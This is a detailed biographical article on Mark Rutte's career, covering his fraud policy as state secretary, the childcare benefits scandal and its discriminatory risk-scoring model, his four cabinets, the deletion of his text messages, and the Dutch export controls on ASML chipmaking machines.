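# Mark Rutte: career from Dutch prime minister to NATO Secretary General

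## From Leiden and Unilever to the VVD leadership, 1985–2010

Mark Rutte, born in The Hague in 1967, is a Dutch politician. He became Secretary General of NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American states, on 1 October 2024. Before that he was prime minister of the Netherlands from 14 October 2010 to 2 July 2024, longer than anyone else. He belongs to the People's Party for Freedom and Democracy (VVD), a centre-right liberal party, and led it from 2006 to 2023.

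Neither the Dutch prime minister nor the NATO Secretary General can give many orders. Dutch voters elect the 150 members of the House of Representatives by proportional representation. No party comes near a majority, so after each election the parties negotiate a coalition in a process called the cabinet formation. If a coalition partner later leaves, the cabinet normally resigns and stays on as a caretaker until the next one takes office. The prime minister chairs the cabinet but cannot dismiss or overrule a minister on his own authority. Each minister runs a department and answers for it to parliament. Ministers, often from other parties, therefore formally decided much of what Dutch governments did under Rutte.

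The Secretary General of NATO is the alliance's chief civil servant. He chairs the North Atlantic Council, where all 32 members must agree before NATO acts, directs the international staff and speaks for the alliance in public. He does not command troops, who are under a separate military chain of command headed in Europe by a general who is traditionally American. Since 1956 he has been able to offer to help members settle a dispute, but he needs their consent to start any mediation or inquiry. The members choose him by consensus, without a formal procedure, for a renewable four-year term. Three former Dutch foreign ministers held the post before Rutte.

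### Leiden and Unilever

Rutte had thought of becoming a concert pianist, but in 1985 he enrolled in history at Leiden University. He wrote his thesis on the patriots' revolt in late eighteenth-century Haarlem. The patriots wanted to curb the influence of the House of Orange, and his supervisor, Simon Groenveld, told Provoost (2010), a journalist at the Leiden university paper *Mare*, that one could see them as forerunners of the liberals. Groenveld hinted at a mark of seven and a half out of ten for the thesis. The department does not release graduation theses.

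Rutte took seven years to finish his degree, which opponents later held against him when he wanted students to finish faster. Groenveld thought the criticism unfair because Rutte had suspended his studies from 1988 to 1991 to chair the JOVD, the VVD's youth organisation. Not counting those three years, he finished in the normal four. Groenveld was puzzled that Rutte never offered this explanation himself.

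The JOVD had quarrels between progressives and conservatives. Alex van Reeuwijk, who sat on its board with Rutte, recalled that Rutte never banged his fist on the table as chairman and that he talked disputes through on café terraces, over cappuccino and apple cake. Provoost collected these memories from friends and teachers on the day Rutte became prime minister, so their warmth is unsurprising. Still, they describe a way of working that suits an office with little power to give orders.

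He graduated in 1992 and joined Unilever, the consumer goods company, where he spent ten years in personnel work. According to NATO Engages' *H.E Mark Rutte*, a speaker's profile from his time as prime minister, he was responsible for staff training and ran several reorganisations. In 1997 he became personnel manager at Van den Bergh Nederland, the subsidiary behind the Calvé brand, and worked on another reorganisation there. NATO's *Mark Rutte*, the alliance's official biography, lists his last company post as director of human resources at the IgloMora Group in 2002. He also stayed active in politics, sitting on the VVD's national board from 1993 to 1997.

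### Social affairs: risk scoring and the Somali letter

On 22 July 2002 Rutte became state secretary (a junior minister) for social affairs and employment in Jan Peter Balkenende's first cabinet. His responsibilities included social assistance, the minimum benefit that municipalities pay to people without other means, and the fight against social security fraud. He kept the post until 17 June 2004, and for four months in 2003, between the first and second Balkenende cabinets, he also sat in the House.

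By his own account, Rutte arrived from a consumer goods company knowing little about the subject. He said this under oath on 7 September 2023 to a parliamentary inquiry into the state's fraud policy. The House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) transcript, *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), covers his two years in the post in detail. He was speaking about his own conduct two decades after the events, and on several points he could say only that he had found nothing about them when preparing.

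His largest project was a new social assistance law, in force from 1 January 2004, which made municipalities responsible for the benefit, including fraud control. To prepare them, the ministry promoted what officials called risk-driven enforcement. Under this method, officials add up a number of indicators, and where the total suggests a higher chance of fraud, they check the people who fit the profile, without needing a fact against any one of them. The older, signal-driven method starts from a fact about one person. For example, a new agency, the Inlichtingenbureau, linked municipal benefit files to other records and notified the municipality when a claimant also had an income, and the municipality then investigated.

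The ministry hired a consultancy, Stimulansz, to find out which methods worked. Stimulansz presented a fraud scorecard from the city of Utrecht, which the ministry recommended to the rest of the country. The card had fourteen indicators, of which two, age and sex, were personal characteristics. It was a simple, early case of the scoring that later figured, in automated form, in the childcare benefits scandal. Rutte supported the approach at the time. According to the minutes of a committee meeting in March 2004, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2004), he told members that steering by risk "rightly" played a growing part in detection, though signals would remain important.

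The inquiry asked whether anyone had looked at the method's drawbacks. Rutte knew of no such study and had not asked for one. Nor had anyone analysed whether the method might discriminate. He argued that the previous cabinet had already told municipalities to work this way, so carrying on was logical. When the chair, Salima Belhaj, objected that a minister always has a choice, he agreed that he meant he had found it logical. He also argued that no minister commissions research into the possible downsides of every measure, and that discrimination was not an issue in the public debate of those years.

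That last claim is only partly convincing. In December 2001 the data protection authority of the time had warned that the government was taking the linking of personal data too lightly, and had pointed out that file matching deliberately singled out particular groups. It also criticised Rutte's own bill because nobody had properly arranged for the supervision of personal data once the municipalities took over. Rutte rejected the advice. In 2023 he maintained that he and the authority had agreed that privacy was important and had differed only on whether the state or the municipal council should be responsible for it.

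Rutte told the inquiry that in late July 2002 the British immigration service informed the ministry that thousands of Somalis (it mentioned 6,000) had moved from the Netherlands to Britain and claimed benefits there while still receiving Dutch assistance. The Dutch inspectorate for work and income concluded that there was a pattern of fraud. In January 2003 Rutte sent every municipality a letter with a step-by-step plan, urging them to identify recipients of Somali descent and re-examine their cases, with attention to identity and living situation. He added that the fraud concerned a minority of the Somali community, but that he considered specific attention to the group justified.

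The evidence in the letter, in which Rutte wrote that he knew of "dozens" of cases, was weaker than the British figure. He told the inquiry that the ministry could only take samples and that counting was up to the municipalities. He never asked them for totals because he thought this would go against the decentralisation of the benefit. Some municipalities replied anyway that they saw few or no problems. Belhaj also raised the legal basis. The article of the assistance law that Rutte had invoked allowed municipalities to re-examine claims but gave no grounds for selecting people by descent. She asked why he didn't have municipalities check everyone who might have gone abroad. He called that a dragnet, too broad for such a specific problem.

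Haarlem shows what happened when a city followed the advice. In the Gemeente Haarlem's *Beantwoording vragen van mevrouw De Jong inzake uitspraak Commissie Gelijke Behandeling* (2007), a reply to a councillor's questions, the city executive reported the results of its checks in 2004:

| Outcome of the checks in Haarlem | Clients of Somali descent |
|---|---|
| Benefit ended | 32 |
| Benefit continued with changes | 4 |
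| Benefit continued unchanged | 48 |
| Total | 84 |

Thirty-two out of 84 is a high share, but it is unclear whether it supports Rutte's suspicion, because the city gave no rate for other claimants checked in the same way and did not state how many of the 32 cases were connected to Britain. Ten people objected to the decisions. The city upheld two objections and rejected eight, but four of those eight terminations were annulled on appeal, so six of the ten contested decisions were overturned. The executive maintained that the remaining terminations were lawful because the clients had not met the conditions for the benefit.

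Two bodies then condemned the method. On 21 December 2006, after a complaint from the regional anti-discrimination bureau, the Equal Treatment Commission found that Haarlem had made a forbidden direct distinction on grounds of race. The city did not contest this. In *Reactie op oordeel Commissie Gelijke Behandeling inzake heronderzoeken WWB onder uitkeringsgerechtigden*, a file prepared by Tijl (2007), it expressed regret and promised to select people in other ways.

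In 2007 the Haarlem district court upheld an appeal by a man of Somali descent whose benefit the city had withdrawn after he refused to let investigators into his home. The judges held that an investigation aimed exclusively at people of Somali descent was racial discrimination, contrary to Article 1 of the Constitution. Research suggesting that a group of Somali claimants had left for Britain without deregistering did not amount to the "objective and reasonable grounds" that could justify an infringement. Michiel van Nispen, a member of the inquiry committee, read the central passages of the ruling aloud to Rutte in 2023.

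By then Rutte led the VVD in parliament. In May 2007 he told the newspaper *Trouw* that the letter was about fighting fraud and had nothing to do with discrimination. He said he would send it again and that the law should change to allow such checks. In 2023 he said it had been unwise to say he would send it again, but he defended the letter as an attempt to fight fraud and repeated that doing nothing would have been a scandal.

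Rutte and Van Nispen also disagreed about the ruling. Rutte took it to mean that targeting a group by descent can be lawful and that the government had merely failed to substantiate its case. He based this on a letter to parliament by Ahmed Aboutaleb, a successor at the ministry, and admitted that he had not checked the judgment. The passage about objective grounds leaves some room for his reading, but the sentence about investigations aimed exclusively at one descent group leaves much less, and Rutte's own letter had recommended that kind of investigation.

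### Higher education: study entitlements

On 17 June 2004 Rutte moved to the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science as state secretary for higher education. He replaced Annette Nijs, who had resigned after a conflict with her minister. He had also succeeded her as chair of the JOVD. The post made him far more visible. Erasmus Magazine's *When Mark Rutte was state secretary, he called on students to occupy* lists among his initiatives a "bureaucracy metre" to cut overheads, a campaign for a public ranking of good and bad institutions, stricter selection of students, and tuition fees that could differ between programmes.

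The most far-reaching plan was for "study entitlements". Public money for higher education would follow the student, who would receive a kind of credit voucher to spend at an institution of their choice. Dissatisfied students could take their remaining credit elsewhere, and the loss of income was supposed to force institutions to improve. Students could have two extra years, after which the credit would expire and they would have to pay for the rest of the degree themselves, which would press them to finish faster.

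Student organisations focused mainly on the second kind of pressure and on the fees. Stef Beek, a former vice chair of the Dutch Student Union, called Rutte a bit of a wolf in sheep's clothing who posed as the students' friend while making room for the market. The plan never became law, because it fell with the second Balkenende cabinet in the summer of 2006, days after Rutte had left the cabinet.

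Rutte gave his critics stronger grounds for attack in 2005, when he said on the television show *Netwerk* that students who were unhappy with their programme should occupy a faculty for a few days. He advised them to buy tape and find the fuse box, and promised to come round for coffee. Soon afterwards students occupied the Maagdenhuis, a University of Amsterdam building, in protest against his plans, but he did not visit them. The authorities cleared the building, the occupiers had to pay fines, and student organisations filed a report against Rutte for incitement. Before he became prime minister, he told the newspaper *NRC* that this had been his biggest political blunder.

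He probably did not make science policy in this job, let alone technology policy. DutchNews' *Who is Mark Rutte?*, a short profile from 2010, describes the brief as higher education and science, while NATO gives only the name of the ministry, which includes "Science". Neither credits him with a measure on research or technology, and the plans that Erasmus Magazine recounts all concern teaching, fees, selection and institutional funding. It is uncertain how far research formally fell under him, and accounts of the post do not mention technology policy.

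### The party leadership

The VVD lost the municipal elections of March 2006, and its parliamentary leader, Jozias van Aartsen, resigned. In the members' vote to choose the lead candidate for the next general election, Rutte ran against Rita Verdonk, the minister for immigration and integration, and the little-known Jelleke Veenendaal. Verdonk was popular but controversial, and more populist than Rutte, the other front-runner. Rutte won on 31 May 2006 with 51.5 percent of the vote. In June he left the government and became the VVD's parliamentary leader.

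In the general election that November, the VVD fell from 28 seats to 22. Dutch voters choose one name from a party's list, and most of a party's supporters pick the first. This time Verdonk, who stood second, received 620,555 votes to Rutte's 553,200. She could now claim to speak for the party's voters, and Rutte could not easily answer that with his narrow win among its members. She went on criticising VVD policy in public, and Rutte expelled her from the parliamentary group on 13 September 2007.

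In 2008 Rutte wrote a new manifesto calling for a small state in which everyone should feel comfortable, "not just the happy few", as DutchNews summarised it. At the general election of June 2010 the VVD won 31 seats and became the largest party in the House for the first time. A majority requires 76 seats, so Rutte needed another 45 from rival parties.

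## The first three cabinets and automated fraud detection, 2010–2021

In the summer of 2010 Rutte's talks with Labour (PvdA), the social-liberal D66 and the green party GroenLinks failed. He then formed a minority cabinet, which is rare in the Netherlands, of the VVD and the Christian Democrats (CDA), who had 52 seats between them. Geert Wilders's radical-right Party for Freedom (PVV) agreed to keep the cabinet in office without supplying ministers, and its 24 seats brought the total to the 76 needed for a majority. The cabinet took office on 14 October 2010, with Rutte as the first liberal prime minister since 1918.

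Wilders did not back a police mission to Kunduz in Afghanistan, so Rutte found his majority with D66, GroenLinks and the small ChristenUnie. In March 2012 Rutte opened talks on 16 billion euros of spending cuts, which the cabinet needed to meet European deficit rules. Wilders walked out after seven weeks, on 21 April, and Rutte offered the cabinet's resignation two days later. D66, GroenLinks and ChristenUnie then negotiated a budget with the caretaker cabinet in three days.

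In the September 2012 election, the VVD won 41 seats and Labour 38. The two rivals formed a cabinet in 54 days, trading concessions and agreeing on further austerity. They had no majority in the Senate, so they needed deals with the opposition. One of these, with D66 and GroenLinks, abolished the basic student grant from September 2015. Students could borrow instead, and in return the supplementary grant rose and repayment terms became more flexible. Erasmus Magazine counts this as Rutte's only success in higher education, and a short-lived one, since the basic grant returned in September 2023. The cabinet was the first since 1998 to serve a full term.

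In the March 2017 election the VVD fell to 33 seats and Labour lost 29. Rutte now needed three coalition partners, the CDA, D66 and ChristenUnie, and forming the cabinet took 225 days, a record at the time. The coalition agreement combined tax cuts with a tighter climate target and a plan to abolish the dividend tax, worth 1.4 billion euros a year. None of the four parties had put the abolition in its election programme, but Shell and Unilever, Rutte's old employer, had lobbied for it in private. The plan was very unpopular, and the cabinet dropped it in 2018.

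### How he governed

Rutte's admirers regard this range of partners as his main achievement. Caroline de Gruyter, a columnist for *Foreign Policy*, has described him as ideologically flexible and pragmatic, willing to accommodate many factions to deal with a problem. Other politicians could also expect him to answer a message within five minutes. Critics say the same record lacks direction. Jon Henley of *The Guardian* saw him as more a manager than a visionary, and Rutte himself said that anyone looking for vision had better visit an optician. He was nicknamed "Teflon Mark" because scandals never seemed to stick to him.

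*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives committee's report on the childcare benefits scandal, includes Rutte's testimony from November 2020. A committee member suggested that his anti-fraud policy had followed incidents rather than thorough analysis. Rutte said that this was perhaps correct but was in the nature of politics. Officials did the analysis, he said, and politicians, who are laymen, tried to draw sensible conclusions from it. When ministers disagreed in 2013 about the tone of a letter on fraud, he concluded that they could combine the two opinions. This method is a practical way to hold a coalition together, but it makes a prime minister dependent on what officials report, and in this case they reported very little.

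### How parents came under suspicion

From 2005 the Dutch state paid part of the cost of childcare. It paid parents in advance, based on their own estimates, and the tax administration settled the account afterwards. Parents always had to contribute something themselves. Because the allowance was highest for the lowest incomes, the poorest families also faced the largest repayment demands if something went wrong. The Ministry of Social Affairs was responsible for the rules, and the tax administration, under a state secretary for finance, carried them out.

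Rutte's first coalition agreement promised a tougher approach to benefit fraud and cut the tax administration's budget. In spring 2013, the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had collected housing and healthcare benefits through fake addresses. Frans Weekers, the VVD state secretary for finance, then ordered more checks before payment. A computer system introduced in 2011 made it possible to do these checks on a larger scale.

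This system selected suspect applications with a "self-learning" risk-classification model, which was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators, including Dutch citizenship. Officials then checked the selected applications by hand and could ask the parents for more documents.

Many families came under suspicion in a different way, through the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF). The tax administration set up this team in August 2013 to find people who organised fraud, such as the owners of dishonest childminding agencies. The team worked from tips from staff and municipal health services. If it suspected an agency, the benefits department could stop the allowances of all the agency's clients and make each family prove its entitlement. Officials assumed that 80 percent of such clients were "bad" and 20 percent "good". Hans Blokpoel,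 who ran the team, admitted under oath that no particular evidence supported these figures.

The case that exposed the method, CAF 11, concerned Dadim, an agency in Eindhoven. On 10 April 2014 officials decided to stop the allowances of around 302 parents, more than a month before anyone inspected the agency's records. After the inspection, the fiscal investigators and the prosecution service concluded there was no evidence of fraud. Almost all the parents had a second nationality.

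### From a check to a debt

A check that found a small fault could ruin a family. If a signature was missing or the parents had not paid all of their own contribution, the benefits department set the allowance at zero and reclaimed the whole year's payments. Parents sometimes had to repay up to 25 times the contribution they owed, although the money had already gone to the childminder.

Parents with debts could normally ask for a repayment plan based on their income, under which collection stopped after two years. The tax administration refused such a plan if it thought the debt arose from malice or gross negligence. The family then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and if it failed, the authorities could seize the car or force the sale of the home. To clear a backlog of 7,000 requests, an official memo of February 2016 proposed automatically attributing malice or gross negligence,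 without verification, to everyone who owed more than 3,000 euros in childcare allowance. It is unclear whether anyone carried out the proposal.

There is no single count of the families harmed, and the available figures measure different things:

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Parents in the CAF 11 case | about 300 |
| Parents in other CAF cases, as known in August 2019 | 8,405, of whom 4,527 had tax or benefit debts |
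| People labelled malicious or grossly negligent, 2012–2019 | 25,000 to 35,000 |
| Parents wrongly accused of fraud, 2005–2019 | about 26,000 |

The groups overlap, and some people in them had committed fraud. But when the finance ministry checked a random sample of the malice and gross negligence cases in 2020, it found the label unjustified in 94 percent of them by the standards of that year. The harm went beyond money. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple, Jurgen and Gerda Deceuninck, who were still fighting to get their children back from foster care.

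### Software, law and officials

The all-or-nothing rule did the most financial damage. It was unrelated to software, and the law did not clearly require it. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, advised the tax administration to judge each case individually and to set a lower allowance where parents had not paid their contribution. He called the strict all-or-nothing reading of the law only arguable. The tax administration adopted that reading, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it until 23 October 2019.

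Two law professors who advised the committee disagreed about how much room officials had after the first rulings. Bert Marseille believed the court would have accepted a milder practice, such as a 10 percent cut for a 10 percent shortfall. Sjoerd Zijlstra thought this possible but unlikely, because the court had treated the strict result as legally binding. The law also had no hardship clause. In 2004 the cabinet at the time had rejected advice to include one, arguing in effect that benefits on this scale had to be processed mechanically.

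The software played a narrower part in the harm, but it was discriminatory. In July 2020 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the model had processed data improperly, at least from March 2016 to October 2018, because it used the applicant's nationality. The authority also objected to stored data on second nationalities, which the tax administration should have deleted in 2014 but still held for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, also lists the unnecessary use of such data to fight organised fraud and to classify risk automatically.

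The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the finance minister, Wopke Hoekstra of the CDA, 2.75 million euros in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, called the case an example of how "unlawful processing with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination, as quoted in *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, a notice from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In April 2022, the AP imposed a larger fine of 3.7 million euros for a separate blacklist of 270,000 people. According to the AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), Wolfsen said that for more than six years the list had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters.

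The model thus made some people more likely to be checked on discriminatory grounds, but a check did not by itself take away any money. Officials and judges turned small faults into large debts, and in the CAF cases officials had also chosen the families. It remains uncertain how many of the ruined families the model had selected. The 2020 committee did not investigate this because the House had left risk profiles that included nationality outside the committee's remit.

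That committee concluded that the legislature, the tax administration and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. A full parliamentary inquiry, before which Rutte also had to defend his 2003 fraud checks on Somalis, examined the data more closely. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), found structural flaws in risk-based supervision across social security and benefits. Agencies had passed on unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores, which worsened the harm. The inquiry also blamed MPs and journalists for pushing for a tough policy, and warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow".

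### SyRI, student grants and the AI action plan

The Ministry of Social Affairs also had a risk-scoring system, called SyRI (System Risk Indication). *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains how it worked. The Inlichtingenbureau, which already linked municipal benefit files when Rutte was state secretary, replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then compared the data with a risk model and sent suspicious cases to the ministry for investigation. An example of an indicator was a couple who lived together but were registered at different addresses, since couples who live apart can claim more. The models used in practice stayed secret.

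On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges found that the legislation was not transparent and verifiable enough. Tamara van Ark, the VVD state secretary for social affairs, did not appeal.

The student-grant algorithm was much simpler. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, wanted to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) gives the formula:

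risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education and is 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the higher vocational levels and 1.0 for universities of applied sciences. R2 combines the student's age with the distance to the parents' address, and R3 depends on age alone. A score of 80 or more meant "very high risk", and 60 to 79 meant "high risk". If R2 and R3 add up to 70, for example, a student at a university of applied sciences scores 70 and counts as high risk. A student of the same age who lives equally far from their parents but is in the lowest vocational training scores 84 and counts as very high risk.

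The formula does not include nationality or descent, yet Erasmus Magazine reported in 2023 that the checks fell almost entirely on students with a migration background, sometimes on very weak evidence. Ronald Plasterk, a Labour education minister, devised the checks, and Robbert Dijkgraaf, education minister in Rutte's fourth cabinet, suspended the algorithm in 2023. The magazine described the policy as a perfect fit with Rutte's outlook but did not hold him solely responsible.

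The government also published its national Strategic Action Plan for AI on 8 October 2019. Mona Keijzer, the CDA state secretary for economic affairs, was responsible for the plan. It aimed to promote AI in business and public services, improve the supply of skills, research and data, and protect public values and fundamental rights.

### What Rutte knew and why he resigned

Rutte's part in the scandal began in June 2013, when the cabinet set up a ministerial committee on fraud, which he chaired. Ivo Opstelten, the VVD justice minister, had suggested the committee. On 14 June officials advised Rutte to tell his colleagues that "everything, but everything must be done to limit fraud". In the autumn the committee set principles for the whole government, including a hard line using all available legal means, citizens' responsibility for claiming correctly, and a business case for each new measure.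 Its strategy also provided for data exchange and risk profiles.

The tax administration already had such a business case. It received 25 million euros for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. This gave it a reason to keep finding errors. Rutte testified that business cases were the limit of what he found acceptable and that hard targets were unwise. He also pointed out that his committee had softened its letter to parliament, which distinguished fraud from honest mistakes and called for proportionate action.

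The letter did not change how officials treated parents. Rutte said his committee had never discussed the CAF cases, and the Dutch House of Representatives report accepts that the committee had virtually no influence on the tax administration, whose campaign was already under way. The report nevertheless names him, with Weekers, Asscher and Weekers's successor Eric Wiebes, among those who helped initiate the hard line. Rutte conceded that the emphasis on fraud may have made officials feel they could cross boundaries, but said this could never justify what happened. His responsibility is therefore mainly for the political pressure. There is no evidence that he ordered or knew of the group stops in 2014.

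The slow response after Rutte learned of the problem is harder to excuse. The council of ministers discussed it regularly from May 2019, and Rutte testified that he was increasingly informed from then on. Vasco Groeneveld, a lawyer for a group of parents, has claimed that Rutte knew of abuses as early as the autumn of 2018. On 7 June 2019 the ministers discussed compensation for the CAF 11 parents, but they waited for an advisory committee, partly because they feared setting a precedent. Menno Snel, the D66 state secretary for finance, let debt collection continue in the other CAF cases until the House forced him to stop it in November. Asked whether the ministers had wanted to help parents or to manage a political problem, Rutte said both were true, but helping parents had been the priority.

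The committee also asked Rutte about a text message of 1 July 2019, in which an adviser told him that Pieter Omtzigt, a CDA member of parliament who was pressing for documents on the affair, could not have them because of the "Rutte doctrine". Rutte said that he did not use the term. He thought officials and ministers must be able to exchange papers without fear of publication until they have taken a decision. The principle is defensible, but here it helped keep a 2017 memo from parliament. In that memo the benefits department's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, had called the department's conduct reprehensible and recommended compensation.

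The report came out on 17 December 2020. Five days later Alexandra van Huffelen, who had taken over responsibility for benefits after Snel resigned, promised each wrongly accused parent at least 30,000 euros. In January GroenLinks announced a motion of no confidence, and Asscher, by then Labour's leader, stepped down on 14 January over his own role. The next day, shortly before the debate on the report, Rutte offered the king the whole cabinet's resignation. He said that the entire system had failed and that the ministers could only bear responsibility for it together.

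DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) describes the resignation as a gesture intended to show responsibility. That seems fair, because Rutte lost little by resigning. An election was due in two months anyway, the cabinet stayed on as caretaker, and he remained the VVD's lead candidate. Only Wiebes, by then minister of economic affairs, left at once.

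### The 2021 election and the record formation

Despite the scandal, the VVD won 34 seats in the election of 15 to 17 March 2021, one more than in 2017, and remained the largest party. The danger to Rutte came during the formation of the next government. On 25 March a photographer captured notes carried by Kajsa Ollongren of D66, one of the two politicians exploring possible coalitions. They included the words "position Omtzigt, function elsewhere", which suggested that someone wanted to move the scandal's most persistent investigator out of parliament. Rutte told reporters that he had not talked about Omtzigt.

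Records of the talks, released on 1 April, showed that Rutte had discussed Omtzigt and had raised the possibility of making him a minister. In a debate that lasted into the early hours of 2 April, Rutte maintained that he had misremembered and had not lied. A motion of no confidence narrowly failed. The House then passed a motion of censure introduced by the leaders of D66 and the CDA, his coalition partners. Every party except the VVD supported it. The censure did not require Rutte to resign, and he remained in office.

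After months of looking for another combination, the same four coalition parties, the VVD, D66, the CDA and ChristenUnie, presented a new agreement on 15 December 2021. Their cabinet took office on 10 January 2022, 299 days after the election, breaking the record Rutte had set in 2017.

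## The fourth cabinet, chip exports to China and the NATO candidacy, 2022–2024

On 18 May 2022, four months into Rutte's fourth cabinet, *de Volkskrant* reported that he had deleted text messages from an old Nokia every day for years. The report revived the doubts many MPs had about his truthfulness after the Omtzigt affair. According to The Independent, *de Volkskrant* had requested his messages on coronavirus policy, noticed gaps in them and gone to court.

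Rutte said the phone had too little storage. He forwarded the messages he thought important to officials for the archive and deleted the rest. "I complied with the directives," he told reporters (Euronews, 2022). But the Archives Act obliges the government to keep important information and make it accessible. According to NL Times' *Dutch PM has been deleting text messages daily for years* (2022), the newspaper objected that nobody could check his choices because no record of the deleted messages existed.

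In an emergency debate the next day, opposition MPs said Rutte was showing the same pattern of "forgetting things" as in the Omtzigt affair and the dividend tax dispute. He conceded nothing, according to Dutch News' *Prime minister says he acted within the law in deleting text messages* (2022), and survived a vote of no confidence.

In October the Information and Heritage Inspectorate concluded that his office had kept fewer messages than it should have. Rutte had decided which messages mattered, but accounts of the report differ on who was to blame. Leiden University's *Wim Voermans discusses the Public Records Act and violations of administrative confidentiality* (2022) states that Rutte himself had broken the law for years. BNN Bloomberg's *Dutch Probe Criticizes PM Rutte's Office for Deleting Nokia Phone Messages* places more of the blame on his officials, who were responsible for archiving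 and for instructing him.

### Why ASML's machines matter

Rutte's governments also had to decide which chipmaking machines ASML, a Dutch company based in Veldhoven, could sell to China. ASML's lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The processors that train and run large AI systems each contain tens of billions of transistors, which fit on a chip only if the patterns are very fine.

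The machines differ mainly in the wavelength of their light. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A standard formula gives the smallest detail that a machine can print in one exposure:

smallest detail = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. It is about 1.35 for an "immersion" DUV machine, which has a layer of water between the lens and the silicon, and 0.33 for the EUV machines of those years. The smallest detail the machines can print is therefore about 36 nanometres for DUV and 10 for EUV.

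Chipmakers can get below 36 nanometres with DUV by splitting a pattern over several exposures, but this takes longer, costs more and makes errors more likely. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, used DUV machines this way to make the A100, Nvidia's leading AI processor of 2020. Banning only EUV sales therefore could not stop China from making capable AI chips.

ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and has 95 percent of the market for the previous generation, DUV, according to Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*. Without Dutch cooperation, American restrictions on chipmaking in China would have had a large gap.

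### American pressure, 2018–2022

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and the Trump administration tried to stop the sale. Alper, Sterling and Nellis (2020) reported in *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had lobbied the Dutch government and that White House officials had shared a classified intelligence report with Rutte. Clingendael Spectator dates this to July 2019 and writes that Rutte agreed to a ban after seeing the report. The Americans argued that chips from the most advanced machines could end up in highly advanced weapons. The report is secret, so it is hard to judge how far the intelligence persuaded him. The Netherlands has refused to license EUV exports to China since 2019.

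On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips, including processors for training AI, and of the equipment to make them. The administration argued that China could use such chips to make weapons, violate human rights and improve its military logistics, according to *Biden's huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023). ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, thought the new rules did not change which lithography machines ASML could ship to China from the Netherlands. Washington therefore needed the Dutch to adopt their own restrictions.

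The Dutch had commercial reasons to hesitate. According to Euronews (2023), ASML sold about 2 billion euros of older equipment to China in 2021 and estimated that new American rules could affect a third of that. On 15 January 2023, two days before Rutte was due at the White House, his trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher of the VVD, signalled on television that the Netherlands might not follow the American rules.

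### Rutte's account of the talks

Rutte denied that he was under pressure. "I don't experience it like that at all," he said at his weekly press conference on 13 January. He said the Netherlands was a world player in this field and could discuss it "from a position of sovereignty, self-confidence". According to Rutte, the talks were about how to keep modern chips out of weapons systems and avoid depending on other countries for technology. He declined to name a country.

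In the public part of the White House meeting on 17 January, Biden said the two countries were in "lockstep" on China (*Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Mark Rutte*, 2023), while Rutte talked about Ukraine. The White House confirmed afterwards that the chip restrictions had come up. In an interview with the Dutch programme *Nieuwsuur*, reported by Reuters, Rutte said he expected a good outcome "step by step". He argued that Western countries should keep their lead in advanced chip technology and that such chips should not serve military purposes "in countries where you do not wish that to happen". He also warned against disrupting the supply of simpler technology.

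Ten days later, officials from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement in Washington. The governments did not publish it. Rutte told reporters that the talks involved "such sensitive material" that his government chose to communicate about them "in a very limited way". He hinted that the details might never become public, according to Bits&Chips' *Export controls won't affect bottom line this year, says ASML*.

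His denial of pressure is hard to take at face value. His successor, Dick Schoof, said in 2025 that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025). But Rutte may well have agreed with much of what Washington wanted. In February 2023 he wrote in the newspaper *NRC* that he could not see how this would be China's century, and predicted a century of democracy "and thus the century of America", in Fortune's translation (2023).

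### The Dutch licence rules

Schreinemacher announced the new controls to parliament on 8 March 2023. Her letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), lists three aims: preventing unwanted uses of Dutch goods, such as in weapons of mass destruction, avoiding long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The cabinet had set out these aims in December 2022, so Rutte's explanations in January closely followed existing policy.

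The cabinet would have preferred international controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that coordinates export control lists. But the group decides by consensus, and Russia is a member, so the Netherlands drew up a national list. The Dutch government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published on 30 June and in force from 1 September, requires companies to obtain a licence from the minister before exporting the listed equipment. It covers lithography machines and some equipment for depositing thin layers of material on silicon.

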